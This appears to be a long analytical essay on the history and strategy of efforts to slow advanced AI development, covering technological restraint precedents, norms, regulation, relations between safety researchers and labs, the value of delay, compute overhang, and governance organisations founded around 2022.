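| Technology | Who held it back, and when | Profit for a developer | Military value | Catching a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep A vaccines | US regulator, 1979 to 2006 | Low | None | Easy, since trials need approval |
| Nuclear power | Regulators, governments and voters in some countries, since the 1960s | Moderate | Some, through its link to weapons | Very easy |
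| Human cloning and gene editing | Scientists and national laws, since the 1990s | Low so far | Little | Hard before a birth |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists themselves, 1974 to 1976, then looser rules | High but distant | High | Hard |
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists and campaigners, since the 1970s | Low, since the whole world shares the benefit | Little | Easy on a large scale |
| Challenge trials | Ethics boards, since the 1970s | Moderate | None | Easy |
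| Advanced AI | | Very high | Very high | Data centres are easy to find, but their use is hard to see |

None of the successes combines high military value with large profits in the near term. Recombinant DNA comes closest, but its profits were still years away when biologists held it back. Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt his cases is that it's often unclear who could have profited. Cheaper electricity or an earlier vaccine is worth a great deal to society, but Pfizer would not have earned much more by finishing two months sooner. He expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the nuclear industry could. He also notes that building a nuclear reactor in the United States soon attracts attention, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

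AI also differs from nuclear power in how many failures people can tolerate. Somebody worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power would be inadequate, because France still built many reactors. Restrictions meant only to delay dangerous AI don't have to be as effective. If most countries made AI as slow and expensive to build as American reactors, dangerous AI would probably arrive later, even if it still arrived.

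The way the restraint worked may also matter. Stopping the construction of nuclear plants kept engineers from learning to build them cheaply, so the technology stagnated. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether this would happen with AI, because a company might make a lot of progress towards dangerous systems while selling little. A reader of *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* suggested drug development as a better comparison than nuclear power, because the research itself needs regulating, not just the finished product. An equivalent rule for AI would require a model to be either incapable or safe at every stage of training. The reader admitted that such a rule might be hard to write down.

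Grace had a more general reason to doubt that economic forces are irresistible. Valuable technologies can go undeveloped for years when nobody is determined to pursue them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness. This was a fair point about AI in its quieter decades, but since 2022 many people have been determined to develop it.

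### Acting alike without a treaty

People who call global restraint impossible often imagine a treaty that every government has signed and every government is tempted to break. Grace replies that huge numbers of people behave alike without any agreement, and she gives some odd examples:

- Almost nobody eats sand. No one wants to, so it's enough that people know what sand is.
- Almost nobody walks about in Victorian dress, although many people find it beautiful. It simply isn't done, and anyone who tried would look strange.
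- People avoid saying certain things in public because others would punish them, and sometimes because others would punish them for failing to punish somebody else. A norm of this kind can last even if few people agree with the reasons for it.

Countries can also adopt similar laws without a treaty. If AI threatens every government's hold on power, each has its own reason to restrict it, and similar national laws would achieve much of what a global law would. Grace cites as evidence that countries with quite different cultures have ended up similarly cautious about many of the technologies on her list.

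Each of these mechanisms has a weak point. People refuse to eat sand because they all see that it is bad for them, but developers who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the likely profits in the billions don't see advanced AI that way. Countries' laws converged on human cloning but not on nuclear power. And a stigma can vanish quickly, since in a small field a few prestigious people can sustain a norm and one of them can end it. For decades climate scientists hardly wrote about geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the end of that taboo to 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

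The largest problem with relying on norms is that they can have exceptions. If a few people break the norm against eating sand, they harm no one else. But suppose twenty organisations could build a dangerous AI, and each is 95% likely to respect a norm against it, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty respect it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even if each were 99% reliable, there would be an 18% chance of at least one violation. An informal norm this reliable would be a success in most areas of life, but it would be a poor way to prevent dangerous AI altogether.

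Such a norm looks much better as a way to slow AI. If nineteen organisations out of twenty stay away, the last has to work without their discoveries, their trained staff and much of their investors' money. Grace guessed, admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she never claimed that stigma would stop everybody. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have since said publicly that the industry should slow its progress, so her guess can begin to be tested. But leaders who are convinced may still do nothing if they expect competitors to carry on.

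### Regulation by people who don't understand AI

Grace disagrees with people who oppose asking governments for help on the grounds that legislators know little about advanced AI and would make the wrong rules. She thinks they confuse making a thing work well, which takes understanding, with getting in its way, which does not, because a car or a country can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. If the goal is only to slow down a broad area of activity, she writes, ignorant regulations "do just fine at that every day". People can dislike genetic engineering without knowing how it works, and their dislike has held it back.

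Alexander argued against a campaign, but he thought some clumsy rules had worked. On Astral Codex Ten, he cites Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and America's restrictions on nuclear power as regulations that effectively stopped an industry. Europe's ban is not quite complete, since farmers there may grow one type of modified maize, but very few do. Farmers in North and South America adopted modified crops anyway, so the rules slowed the industry in Europe more than they slowed the technology.

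The strep A rule supports Grace in that it slowed research for a generation, and did so by accident. It counts against her in that the products it was written for had left the market by the time the FDA removed it, while the vaccines it held up were the purified ones that the panel considered much safer. Something similar happened with nuclear power. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* finds that the accident led to longer construction delays in democracies, which consequently kept older and less safe plants running. The researchers estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of more than 318 million years of life, mostly because of air pollution, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. They warn that this figure only illustrates what might have happened if the industry had kept growing at its earlier rate. Opponents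 of geoengineering block experiments because nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments.

A rule meant to slow AI could fail by slowing safety work as much as everything else. If dangerous AI were ten years away and researchers needed twelve years to solve alignment, a regulation that halved the speed of all AI research would change those times to twenty and twenty-four years, and alignment would still come too late. If the same regulation slowed alignment research by only a quarter, the solution would take sixteen years and arrive in time. With these numbers, a rule helps only if it multiplies the time to dangerous AI by at least 1.2 times as much as it multiplies the time to alignment.

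A badly designed rule could easily slow the wrong work. Requiring months of paperwork before anyone may study a powerful model, for example, would hinder independent safety researchers more than a company with a large legal department. A crude limit on computing power is more likely to work, because building stronger models usually takes far more of it than studying them does. Grace is probably right that poorly informed regulation would slow AI, but the people asking for it still need to know enough to say which part should be slowed.

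Regulators' incentives favour caution even when their knowledge is poor. Korzekwa observes that officials and ethics boards are blamed if they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well and are not held to account for good things they turned down. He considers this incentive powerful and sees no particular reason to expect it to work differently for AI. However, the incentive wouldn't help much in a government that blames its regulators for losing a race.

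### The fear of betraying friends

The other objection to slowing AI was social. In 2022 the people trying to make AI safe and the people trying to make it powerful went to the same parties and often worked for the same companies. In his August essay, Alexander compared this to a world in which Greenpeace and Exxon belonged to the same "fossil fuel community". He described the AI companies and the alignment researchers as allies of a sort, and asked whether the researchers should turn against the companies.

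He thought the safety community had a lot to lose. Several companies had safety teams that did good work, with generous funding and access to the companies' latest models. Alignment research also needed recruits, and most potential recruits were students, academics and open-source programmers who liked AI research and had nothing against safety. If the safety community tried as hard as it could to prevent AI research, these people might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life.

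Alexander also hoped friendly companies would help with stopgaps. One team was trying to get laboratories to agree on a policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sometimes said he might slow down when superintelligence was close. Given these possible benefits, Alexander found the case for betrayal "pretty slim", since it would mostly damage the companies closest to the safety community.

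Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, predicted that trying to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like scientific progress, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought it would also be massively counterproductive, because AI researchers would come to see the safety community as enemies, weirdos and Luddites. Grace also reports Yudkowsky's worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top laboratories.

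Grace answers Byrnes's first prediction with her precedents, since governments regularly regulate things that create jobs and cure diseases. In answering the second, she mainly objects to the word "defecting", which people used for breaking with the laboratories. She argues that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and that many of them agree the risk is serious, so asking for caution serves their interests too. A demand for caution wouldn't violate their rights either, because they have no right to endanger everyone else. She finds it odd to speak of cooperation when one side goes ahead with building dangerous AI and the other is afraid even to state its interests.

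The laboratories might still retaliate. In that case, she writes, people should say "we might get punished" and stop suggesting that they would be acting dishonourably. She adds that talk of betrayal can be self-fulfilling. If you described every evening with your friends as cheating on your partner, your partner might reasonably start to feel hurt.

All this is persuasive about the ethics, but it doesn't show that Alexander's forecast is wrong. Behaving honourably doesn't protect a safety team from losing its funding. Grace concedes that people in control of AI might react badly, but she doesn't estimate how likely that is or how much harm it would do. She does offer a way to reduce the harm, which is for people outside the safety community to take up the cause. Most people with a stake in AI are outside it, and they wouldn't be betraying its friends. She complains that people strategise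 for a "we" without asking who that is, and then give up because the safety community has no good move. A trade union or the government of Estonia, for example, has no friendship with DeepMind to lose. But the laboratories might still notice that people in the safety community had urged some of these outsiders to act.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a later post from AI Impacts, suggests that the two groups mixed for a deeper reason than tactics. Both believed that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI was the best tool for building it. They disagreed mainly about how hard alignment would be. Most environmentalists, by contrast, don't think fossil fuels are the key to a good future. The post compares AI safety researchers to the minority who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, by scrubbing sulphur from coal smoke or building pipelines that leak less.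 It would not be surprising if one of those environmentalists founded a fracking company, and safety researchers had similarly founded or joined AI companies.

The post expresses a wish for more people who want space travel, abundant energy and an end to disease but would rather work on these directly than build AGI to do it. If its explanation is right, people were reluctant to call for a slowdown partly because they didn't want one. A person who expects AGI to bring a glorious future will regret every year of delay in a way that a typical voter won't. The explanation also implies that Byrnes was too quick to assume that voters shared his community's enthusiasm.

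### What happened once people asked

Calls for restraint became common in March 2023, with the open letter asking for a six-month pause. The large laboratories didn't pause, but they didn't cut off the safety community. That May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Alexander had warned of a quite different response, but his forecast was never fully tested, because most alignment researchers had not treated the laboratories as enemies.

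The benefits of the alliance turned out to be insecure for other reasons. OpenAI broke up its new team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Commercial pressure had done the damage that Alexander feared from hostile campaigning. The goodwill that people were keeping quiet to protect was therefore less valuable, at least at OpenAI.

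The researchers reacted better than Byrnes had expected. The 1,337 employees who asked the US government to help them pace AI progress worked at the companies he thought would come to see such requests as an attack. They are a minority, and no doubt more worried than their colleagues, but they show that not everybody who builds AI sees people who ask for a slowdown as enemies.

Some investors and executives did retaliate. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund, Leading the Future, with over $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI rules. Grace's phrase "we might get punished" describes this well, but the punishment fell on politicians and was a response to actual legislation. That is different from a laboratory shutting out alignment researchers because their friends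 had signed a letter.

Public opinion has moved furthest from what Byrnes assumed. In 2022 Grace relied mainly on a few surveys and her own conversations, including one with a make-up artist who ranted at length about the dangers of advanced AI. She suspected that most people hardly needed convincing of these dangers, though they didn't consider them the world's most pressing problem. In December 2022, the month of her essay, the Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The figure was 52% by August 2023 and 50% in 2025. Most of the change therefore came within months of ChatGPT's release, and concern didn't rise further over the next two years even as models became far more capable.

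In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question combines catastrophic risk with data privacy, so it can't show how many would accept a slowdown for safety alone. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, asked more directly and found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

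It is easy to say yes to a pollster, and none of these surveys asked people to give up a product they use or a job that depends on AI. In Germany, opposition to nuclear power began with local protests over a planned plant at Wyhl and led to the creation of the Greens, a party that helped pass a slow phase-out. Merkel's government reversed that decision and chose to close the plants for good only after Fukushima, when the protests had become too large to ignore.

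## What a year of delay is worth

Grace thought that people probably couldn't avoid AGI forever, and that even a huge effort might delay it by only a couple of years. Whether such a short delay is worthwhile depends partly on what people give up for it. For the safety community, that was mainly alignment research, because most of the people who might work on delay would otherwise have been doing research.

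In November 2022 Thomas Larsen, who later helped write *AI 2027*, argued on LessWrong with Wasil and Jimenez that many alignment researchers and community-builders should switch to "buying time", meaning work whose main benefit is to delay dangerous AI. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already doing this and recommended 40 to 60%. Among community-builders, who mostly recruit new researchers, they wanted the share to rise from about 10% to 20 to 40%. A few months earlier, all three had nearly always advised technical people to work on the central problems of alignment.

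They assumed that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work. Under those assumptions, they argued that a year of delay does more good than a year of one person's research because it gives every alignment researcher an extra year, including the best ones, who they guessed might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical researcher. They also thought more people were suited to working on delay than to alignment research, because someone with ordinary research skills can turn a known argument into a convincing experiment or run a good conference, but few people can invent a new approach to alignment. They expected that a laboratory worried enough to slow down would probably also sacrifice more for safety, trust its rivals more and be less likely to release a dangerous system.

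### How much delay makes up for a year of research

A made-up but plausible example shows how strong the argument about the whole field is. Suppose there are 300 equally productive alignment researchers. If one leaves research for a year to work on delaying AI, the field loses one person-year of research. Each day of delay gives the field 300 person-days, so that person breaks even by delaying AI by 1/300 of a year, or about 1.2 days. Larsen and colleagues had a rough estimate, which they were still revising, that an hour of a researcher's time spent on delay would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research. With 300 researchers, that means one person could delay AI by about two to six days for every year of work.

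The figure of 300 comes from Linch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Wasil had posted a link to the piece under his first name (Akash (2022), *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*). Linch also guessed that 30,000 people were trying to advance AI. If one person's effort only cancels out the work of one of them for a year, progress slows by one part in 30,000, which gains about 18 minutes. Across 300 alignment researchers, that adds up to about 88 hours of work, a hundredth of the year of research the field gave up. To justify the switch, a person would have to be a hundred times better at delaying AI than at alignment research.

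Another commenter, Emrik, thought the number of people advancing AI made no difference, because it lowers the chances of alignment research as well. Linch replied that the two activities meet different resistance. Every major laboratory would use an alignment method if it were as easy to install as a free software package, but asking people not to build AGI gets harder as more people want to build it. Emrik accepted this, but pointed out that a larger field also has more people for a good argument to reach or a good rule to restrain.

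The hundredfold gap applies to work that affects one developer for one year. Persuasion can do better if its effects last. With ten years to go, someone who persuades ten average developers a year to leave the field permanently removes a hundred person-years of work for each year of effort, which is enough to break even. But laboratories would replace most of the people who left.

Projects that change what many developers do at once, such as promoting secrecy about methods, have better prospects. Larsen and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM paper described a design change that made training about 15% faster. Better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computation by about 3.5 a year, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), so a 15% gain equals roughly forty days of algorithmic progress. Keeping the change secret would have delayed rivals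 by less than that, because they were also buying more chips and would eventually have found it themselves. Even so, a delay of a few days across the field would more than justify a year of one researcher's work arguing for secrecy.

A good test for dangerous capabilities could achieve much more, or it might achieve nothing. If ten people spend three years building one, the field loses 30 researcher-years, which a tenth of a year of delay would make up for. The project therefore breaks even if it has a 10% chance of delaying dangerous AI by a year.

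The gap also shrinks if some researchers are much better than others. Max Clarke, replying to Linch, guessed that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and about 3,000 were really advancing AI. If each of those 30 is worth 50 of the other 270 alignment researchers, one of the 270 who leaves would need to delay AI by about five hours to make up for the lost work. Cancelling the work of one of the 3,000 would delay it by about three hours.

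This assumption matters even more for the proposal as a whole. If 80% of 300 equal researchers work on alignment and AI is ten years away, they will do 2,400 years of work before it arrives. If only half work on alignment, they need sixteen years to do as much, so the other half must delay AI by six years. But if the 30 best researchers stay in research and only ordinary ones leave, a delay of just under seven months is enough. Larsen and colleagues thought it was extremely hard to tell which junior researchers would become exceptional, but relatively easy to tell who was in the top 10 or 20%. If they were right about that and about how much better the best researchers are, their proposal was much less reckless than it sounds.

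All these calculations measure research by adding up hours. Emrik argued that a useful idea makes other researchers more productive once they have learned it, so counting hours undervalues early work. Outreach can spread in the same way, and Emrik didn't know how to balance the two. Emrik at first called the argument about the whole field perhaps the most important thing they had read on the forum, but became substantially less optimistic about it after further thought.

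### What else can happen in a year

Grace gave several reasons why a delay of a year or two would be valuable. Safety and policy work would continue during the extra year, as would everything else that eight billion people do, and the year would matter even if only a tiny part of that was useful. International relations change often, so a government that refuses to cooperate now may be willing to later. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic spread, and people who come to support a delay during its first year may allow a second. Finally, she thought it better to face doom after a couple of years of random events than today.

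The possibility of random events favors delay only if one is pessimistic about AI. People who expect a catastrophe have more to gain than to lose from surprises, but those who think AI is going fairly well might prefer to avoid them.

Americans' concern about AI rose during 2023, which gives some support to her argument about public opinion. But the rise followed the release of ChatGPT, and a slowdown that delayed such products might have delayed the concern too. A year of delay is more likely to change minds if people can already see what AI does, which is one reason its timing matters.

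### A year now or a year at the end

If laboratories publish less or some of their staff resign, researchers get more time with the systems that exist then. If a failed test makes a laboratory and its rivals stop just before it releases a dangerous model, researchers get more time with systems that are almost dangerous. Larsen and colleagues called this second kind of delay "end time" and valued it much more than the first. Stein-Perlman later preferred slowing down in crunch time for similar reasons.

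Both kinds of delay give a growing field longer to recruit people and understand the problem. Both also help with research that extra staff can't speed up because each step depends on the one before. But only a delay near the end lets researchers study the kind of system that will be dangerous. It also lets them use powerful AI assistants, which Larsen and colleagues thought could make a year of alignment research 5 to 10 times as valuable as one in 2022. In the example with 300 equal researchers, someone who can delay AI at that point breaks even by delaying it three to six hours.

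They recognised that this depends on the assistants helping alignment research more than capabilities research. If assistants speed up both equally and only the largest training runs have stopped, the laboratories will use the time to improve their algorithms.

A commenter called Mau thought the phrase "buying time" obscured the difference between time gained early and the more valuable time gained near the end. In Mau's view, slowing AI in 2022 would mostly have gained early time, and if careful laboratories gave up their lead to do it, they would have less time near the end. Mau preferred standards, regulation and agreements that would prevent a race at that stage.

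### The projects on offer

A week after the first post, *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), by the same three people, two of them now using screen names, listed projects for anyone who wanted to help. In a comment on the list, Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote that he thought about half of the projects would do harm if people did them badly, which would probably happen if many people tried. He thought the other half were great, but that the way to do them was to join a laboratory's safety or governance team.

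| Project | How it might delay AI | Shah's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to AGI researchers about the risk | Some have never heard the main arguments, and others have doubts that a conversation could settle | Harmful on a large scale, because most people argue the case badly |
| Write material that ties the arguments to experiments | Many researchers distrust purely philosophical arguments | Good if one of the few people who argue well does it |
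| Demonstrate alignment failures | A clear failure could persuade a laboratory to hold a model back | Probably harmful on a large scale, since the demonstration that spreads furthest won't be the most accurate |
| Find flaws in the alignment methods that laboratories plan to use | Laboratories that trust those methods see less need for caution | Makes alignment researchers look quarrelsome, though worth doing for other reasons |
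| Bring laboratory staff and outside researchers together | They may come to trust each other and agree on precautions | Much easier for an employee, who doesn't have to get round confidentiality rules |
| Support laboratories' safety and governance teams | These teams can argue for secrecy and delay | Strongly in favour, but by joining them |
| Develop safety standards | Other laboratories may copy one that adopts them | Much easier from inside, where people know what is feasible |

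The demonstrations included the Evaluations Project, in which Beth Barnes's team was developing tests that a laboratory could run before releasing a model. Orpheus16 and colleagues also mentioned Encultured, a company making a video game in which developers could watch how an AI behaved. They ranked outreach, demonstrations and events as the most important projects. They thought one or two very good teams could run all the events needed, while five or more could usefully work on demonstrations.

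David Johnston, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why they didn't call all this "persuading AI researchers", since that was most of its aim. The plainer name would have made the projects' weak point easier to see. They needed people who could persuade, and Shah had evidence that such people were rare.

### Two out of nineteen

Shah had asked at least 19 people to convince him that AI alignment was worth working on. Only two gave an argument he didn't consider clearly flawed. One argued that the risk was not trivially small, and the other that it was speculative but worth investigating. He estimated that about 50 people in the world could make an argument that met his standard, or perhaps 20 if they had to write it beforehand and couldn't adjust it as he objected.

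OpenAI had trained a model called InstructGPT to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. It already seemed to do what its users wanted whenever it could. Shah asked why people shouldn't expect a larger version to do the same, and many of the others had no good answer.

Shah was the only judge in this informal test, and he didn't choose the people at random. Even if he had, a result of 2 out of 19 would be consistent with a true pass rate from about 1% to 33%. But a pass rate of 33% would still be discouraging for anyone who wanted half the field to do outreach.

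JanB suggested in a reply that researchers hadn't practised. Somebody can do useful technical work without being able to defend the whole case for it, and JanB expected to need one to three months to learn a case that would satisfy Shah. Shah agreed this was possible but doubted many people would bother. He had heard many proposals for outreach to AI researchers that didn't seem likely to involve such preparation.

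LawrenceC had tried a similar experiment and found other faults. People cited the machine-learning literature wrongly, or treated an unusual result as settled. But he thought that people who are better at explaining than at research should use that talent, and that Shah undervalued a general feeling that AI is risky. Shah agreed that this feeling matters, but answered that it can lead to the wrong precautions. People with only a vague idea that AI is unreliable might agree to keep it away from nuclear weapons but ignore the general-purpose models that worried him most. He was also uncomfortable with a plan that would work only by spreading false beliefs.

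Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further in a comment on the original post. He was considering this kind of work himself, but thought the world would get a lot worse if many people followed the advice. A community that spent most of its time on something close to political advocacy would be tempted to exaggerate and would soon stop thinking clearly. Telling people how powerful AGI will be also seems to make many of them want to build it, so some outreach might bring AGI closer. Larsen and colleagues had themselves warned that many of the projects had serious risks and would work only if done extremely well, which is hard to reconcile with recommending such work for about half the field.

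In January 2024 a reader returned to Shah's comment to say that events had supported him, because the educated, left-leaning people the reader met online mostly dismissed talk of extinction as industry hype. On the other hand, the Center for AI Safety, whose outreach Larsen and colleagues had praised, organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that laboratory heads signed. That fits Shah's view fairly well, since a few skilled people approached a small number of important ones.

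Shah's preference for working inside laboratories is more doubtful. Habryka thought that talented people who had joined laboratories to gain influence had mainly helped the laboratories build AGI faster. Staff know more about what their employer might accept, but they also depend on that employer. OpenAI, for example, broke up its alignment team in 2024. Outsiders are better placed to develop tests that a laboratory might not like.

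### Whether developers catch up after a pause

Some of the time gained by a delay can also be lost afterwards, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve while developers wait, which creates an overhang. If the computation that a developer can afford triples every year, a two-year pause allows the next model to use nine times as much as the last. The developer might then skip the intermediate models that safety researchers would have spent those two years studying. The public would also have less time to get used to each new level of ability.

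AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause in AI development. In one, developers catch up to an underlying curve of progress, so dangerous AI arrives when it would have without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything by a year. It puts the actual delay somewhere in between. Complete catch-up is unlikely because developers learn by doing. For example, a training run of 10^28 operations will go better for a developer who did one of 10^27 a year earlier.

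If the last years before dangerous AI are the most valuable for research, a pause can do harm even when developers make up only part of the lost time. Suppose a one-year pause now gives researchers an extra year with today's systems, but developers later recover a fraction c of that year by moving faster through those last years. If time in the last years is worth v times as much as time now, the pause is worth 1 − cv years of today's research. It does harm if developers recover more than half of the year when v is 2, or more than a fifth when v is 5, the low end of the estimate for research with AI assistants. The loss is smaller if developers catch up right after the pause, long before the last years.

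*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that developed unusually fast after people had held them back, and concluded that such overhang is uncommon. Land speed records were a partial example, but the faster progress didn't last, and few people ever put much effort into breaking them. The US navy between the world wars may be another example, but the other great powers' navies are not. This makes complete catch-up look less likely, though computing hardware has improved so much faster than ships or cars that the comparison may not tell us much.

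At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta were probably using less than half. After a pause, a leading developer could therefore expand quickly by buying or renting chips that others had been using, even if nobody had made any new ones. But it could do the same without a pause, so a pause wouldn't cause this part of the overhang.

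Progress in algorithms may depend on computing power too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the length of the tasks that AI can finish, and predicts that this length will grow half as fast if computing power does. If so, a limit that reduced the computing power available for research would also slow progress in algorithms and leave less to catch up on. A limit on only the largest training runs would not, because researchers could keep experimenting with smaller ones.

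### Waiting near the edge

Models from 2026 suggest that the timing of a pause matters in another way. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory moves through a "takeoff period" of rapidly growing capability, and the systems it already has could cause a catastrophe while it waits. A pause therefore adds risk at the capability level where the laboratory stops. When the laboratory resumes, it has more computing power, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster and faces less risk there. For a pause in which the laboratory learns nothing, the two effects cancel out if the pause begins 12.8 months into the period, and a later pause raises the overall risk.

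Larsen and colleagues preferred delay near the end, which seems to contradict this, but they were thinking of a pause in which researchers learn a great deal. They also gave little attention to the danger from models that a laboratory has trained but not released. A late pause is therefore most valuable if people use it well and can contain the systems they already have.

Surprisingly, catching up quickly reduces the risk in this model. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each dangerous level, so the total risk rises only if each month becomes more than twice as dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* identifies that possibility as the real worry about overhang, and reports that the AI Futures Project has warned of a very fast takeoff if an international agreement ends with a lot of computing power unused. Doubling the speed could well make each month more than twice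 as dangerous, because safety researchers need a certain amount of time to test each model and might have to skip some tests.

Growing computing power can also weaken an agreement while it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower six months behind. It assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke a joint pause at the start. If it broke the pause after 24 months, it would need only about 5.7 months. At first, inspectors could safely take most of a year to discover cheating, but they would eventually have less than half as long. Stopping the growth in computing power as well would avoid this, but governments would have to control the supply of chips and not just their use.

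How a pause ends may matter as much as how long it lasts. AI Impacts recommends against a ceiling on training runs that expires all at once, and prefers one that rises gradually or is replaced by safety tests on each run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that only a stable, long-term moratorium may gain enough time to solve the critical safety problems. This moratorium would allow harmless uses such as specialised medical AI from the start and add others as people understood the systems better. It could also release the unused computing power slowly, but only if it survived changes of government, which nobody yet knows how to ensure.

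### Spending the delay too early

Sometimes developers can delay only for as long as they are ahead of less careful competitors. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others had a lead of more than six months. If a final year is worth at least five ordinary ones, as estimated, then by using six months of that lead in 2022 those laboratories would have gained six months of research and lost the equivalent of at least two and a half years later. Larsen thought the danger of handing the lead to a less careful developer was the strongest argument against the proposal.

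Grace listed this among several reasons why fast progress might be safer for the time being. Progress should be smoother if people build whatever they can as soon as they can. That makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, and people are less likely to trust a system that is more powerful than they realise. If growth in hardware spending sets the long-run pace, a burst of progress now might also mean slower progress later. Dangerous AI would then arrive on the same date, but researchers would have spent longer working with advanced systems. Grace found these arguments plausible, but she thought each could go either way and knew of no decisive analysis.

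The argument for saving delay for later assumes that the supply is fixed. A laboratory's lead over its rivals is roughly fixed, though it can disappear before anybody uses it. But public support for a law can grow, because a first small restriction may make a second one easier to pass, as Grace hoped. Delays also take a long time to arrange, so waiting until the end to begin would probably mean getting none.

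Preparing early for a later delay can avoid much of this problem. The tests that Barnes's team was developing didn't slow anyone down in 2022, so they didn't create an overhang or use up anyone's lead. Mau pointed out that antitrust law was an obstacle that needed attention well in advance, because competing companies may break it by agreeing to hold back a product, even for safety. Mau suggested changing how governments write or enforce that law, or setting up a standards body through which laboratories could agree on which models not to train.

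## Governance interest and the organisations founded around 2022

AI governance includes the standards body and the changes to antitrust law that Mau wanted, as well as the study of such rules. Governance overlaps with slowing AI, but a person can work on either without the other. A law that makes companies report accidents, protect their models from thieves or pay for the harm they cause could make AI safer without delaying it. A laboratory that abandons a training run because its staff are frightened delays AI without any law. Some rules both govern AI and slow it, such as requiring a licence to train a very large model. Others might speed AI up, such as a single lenient national law that saved companies time by replacing fifty different state laws.

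More people took up AI governance in 2022, but this doesn't show that more people wanted to slow AI down. Someone can work in governance without trying to delay AI, for example by advising a ministry on how to buy AI safely.

### The field before 2022

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its researchers started the Centre for the Governance of AI there in 2018. The centre left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. At Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2012 and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016. In Washington, Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy over five years.

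These groups had already proposed many ideas that later became popular. In 2020 Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, several of them from the Oxford and Cambridge centres, recommended that outside auditors check what AI companies say about their systems. Governments were also working on AI policy for their own reasons. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, a year before the first alarm.

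In his August 2022 essay, Scott Alexander wrote that AI governance had brilliant academics and hard-working civil servants who had good reasons to be tight-lipped, but he didn't get the sense that they had many breakthroughs to show. When he asked them what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that "maybe the plan is a secret". When he doubted that China would ever agree to a deal, they asked whether getting one was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

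One commenter on lc's post had described something like a plan that April. Governance researchers aimed much of their outreach at governments and some at laboratories, but not at the public. Part of the plan was to become experts whom governments already relied on when a crisis came, because governments may then accept drastic measures from such experts, as they did with the COVID lockdowns. The commenter guessed that officials would trust a group less if it had previously caused trouble with grassroots campaigns.

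This may explain some of what Alexander encountered. It is a plan for getting experts heard, and it leaves open what they would then recommend. It also gave governance researchers a reason, apart from any friendship with the laboratories, to avoid publicly calling for a slowdown.

Most of the people who argued for delay in 2022 came from outside AI governance. lc had not heard of effective altruism's governance branch when another commenter asked about it. Larsen and colleagues acknowledged that they had talked mainly to technical researchers, had less experience of the governance community, and had thought even less about measures involving governments. They said some of their ideas might already be widespread in that community. Slowing AI and AI governance were therefore more separate in 2022 than they appear in hindsight.

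### What began around 2022

The table covers six organisations and projects started around this time. The last column gives a judgement about whether the alarm that began in April 2022 could have caused each one.

| Organisation or project | Began | Kind of work | First large funding | Purpose | Did the alarm cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Late 2021, with a public launch in April 2022 | Technical | About $10 million from venture investors | Do alignment research on a larger scale | Almost certainly not |
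| AI Governance and Strategy team at Rethink Priorities | Grew out of work begun in 2021 | Governance | The parent organisation's donors | Research for policymakers and funders | Probably not |
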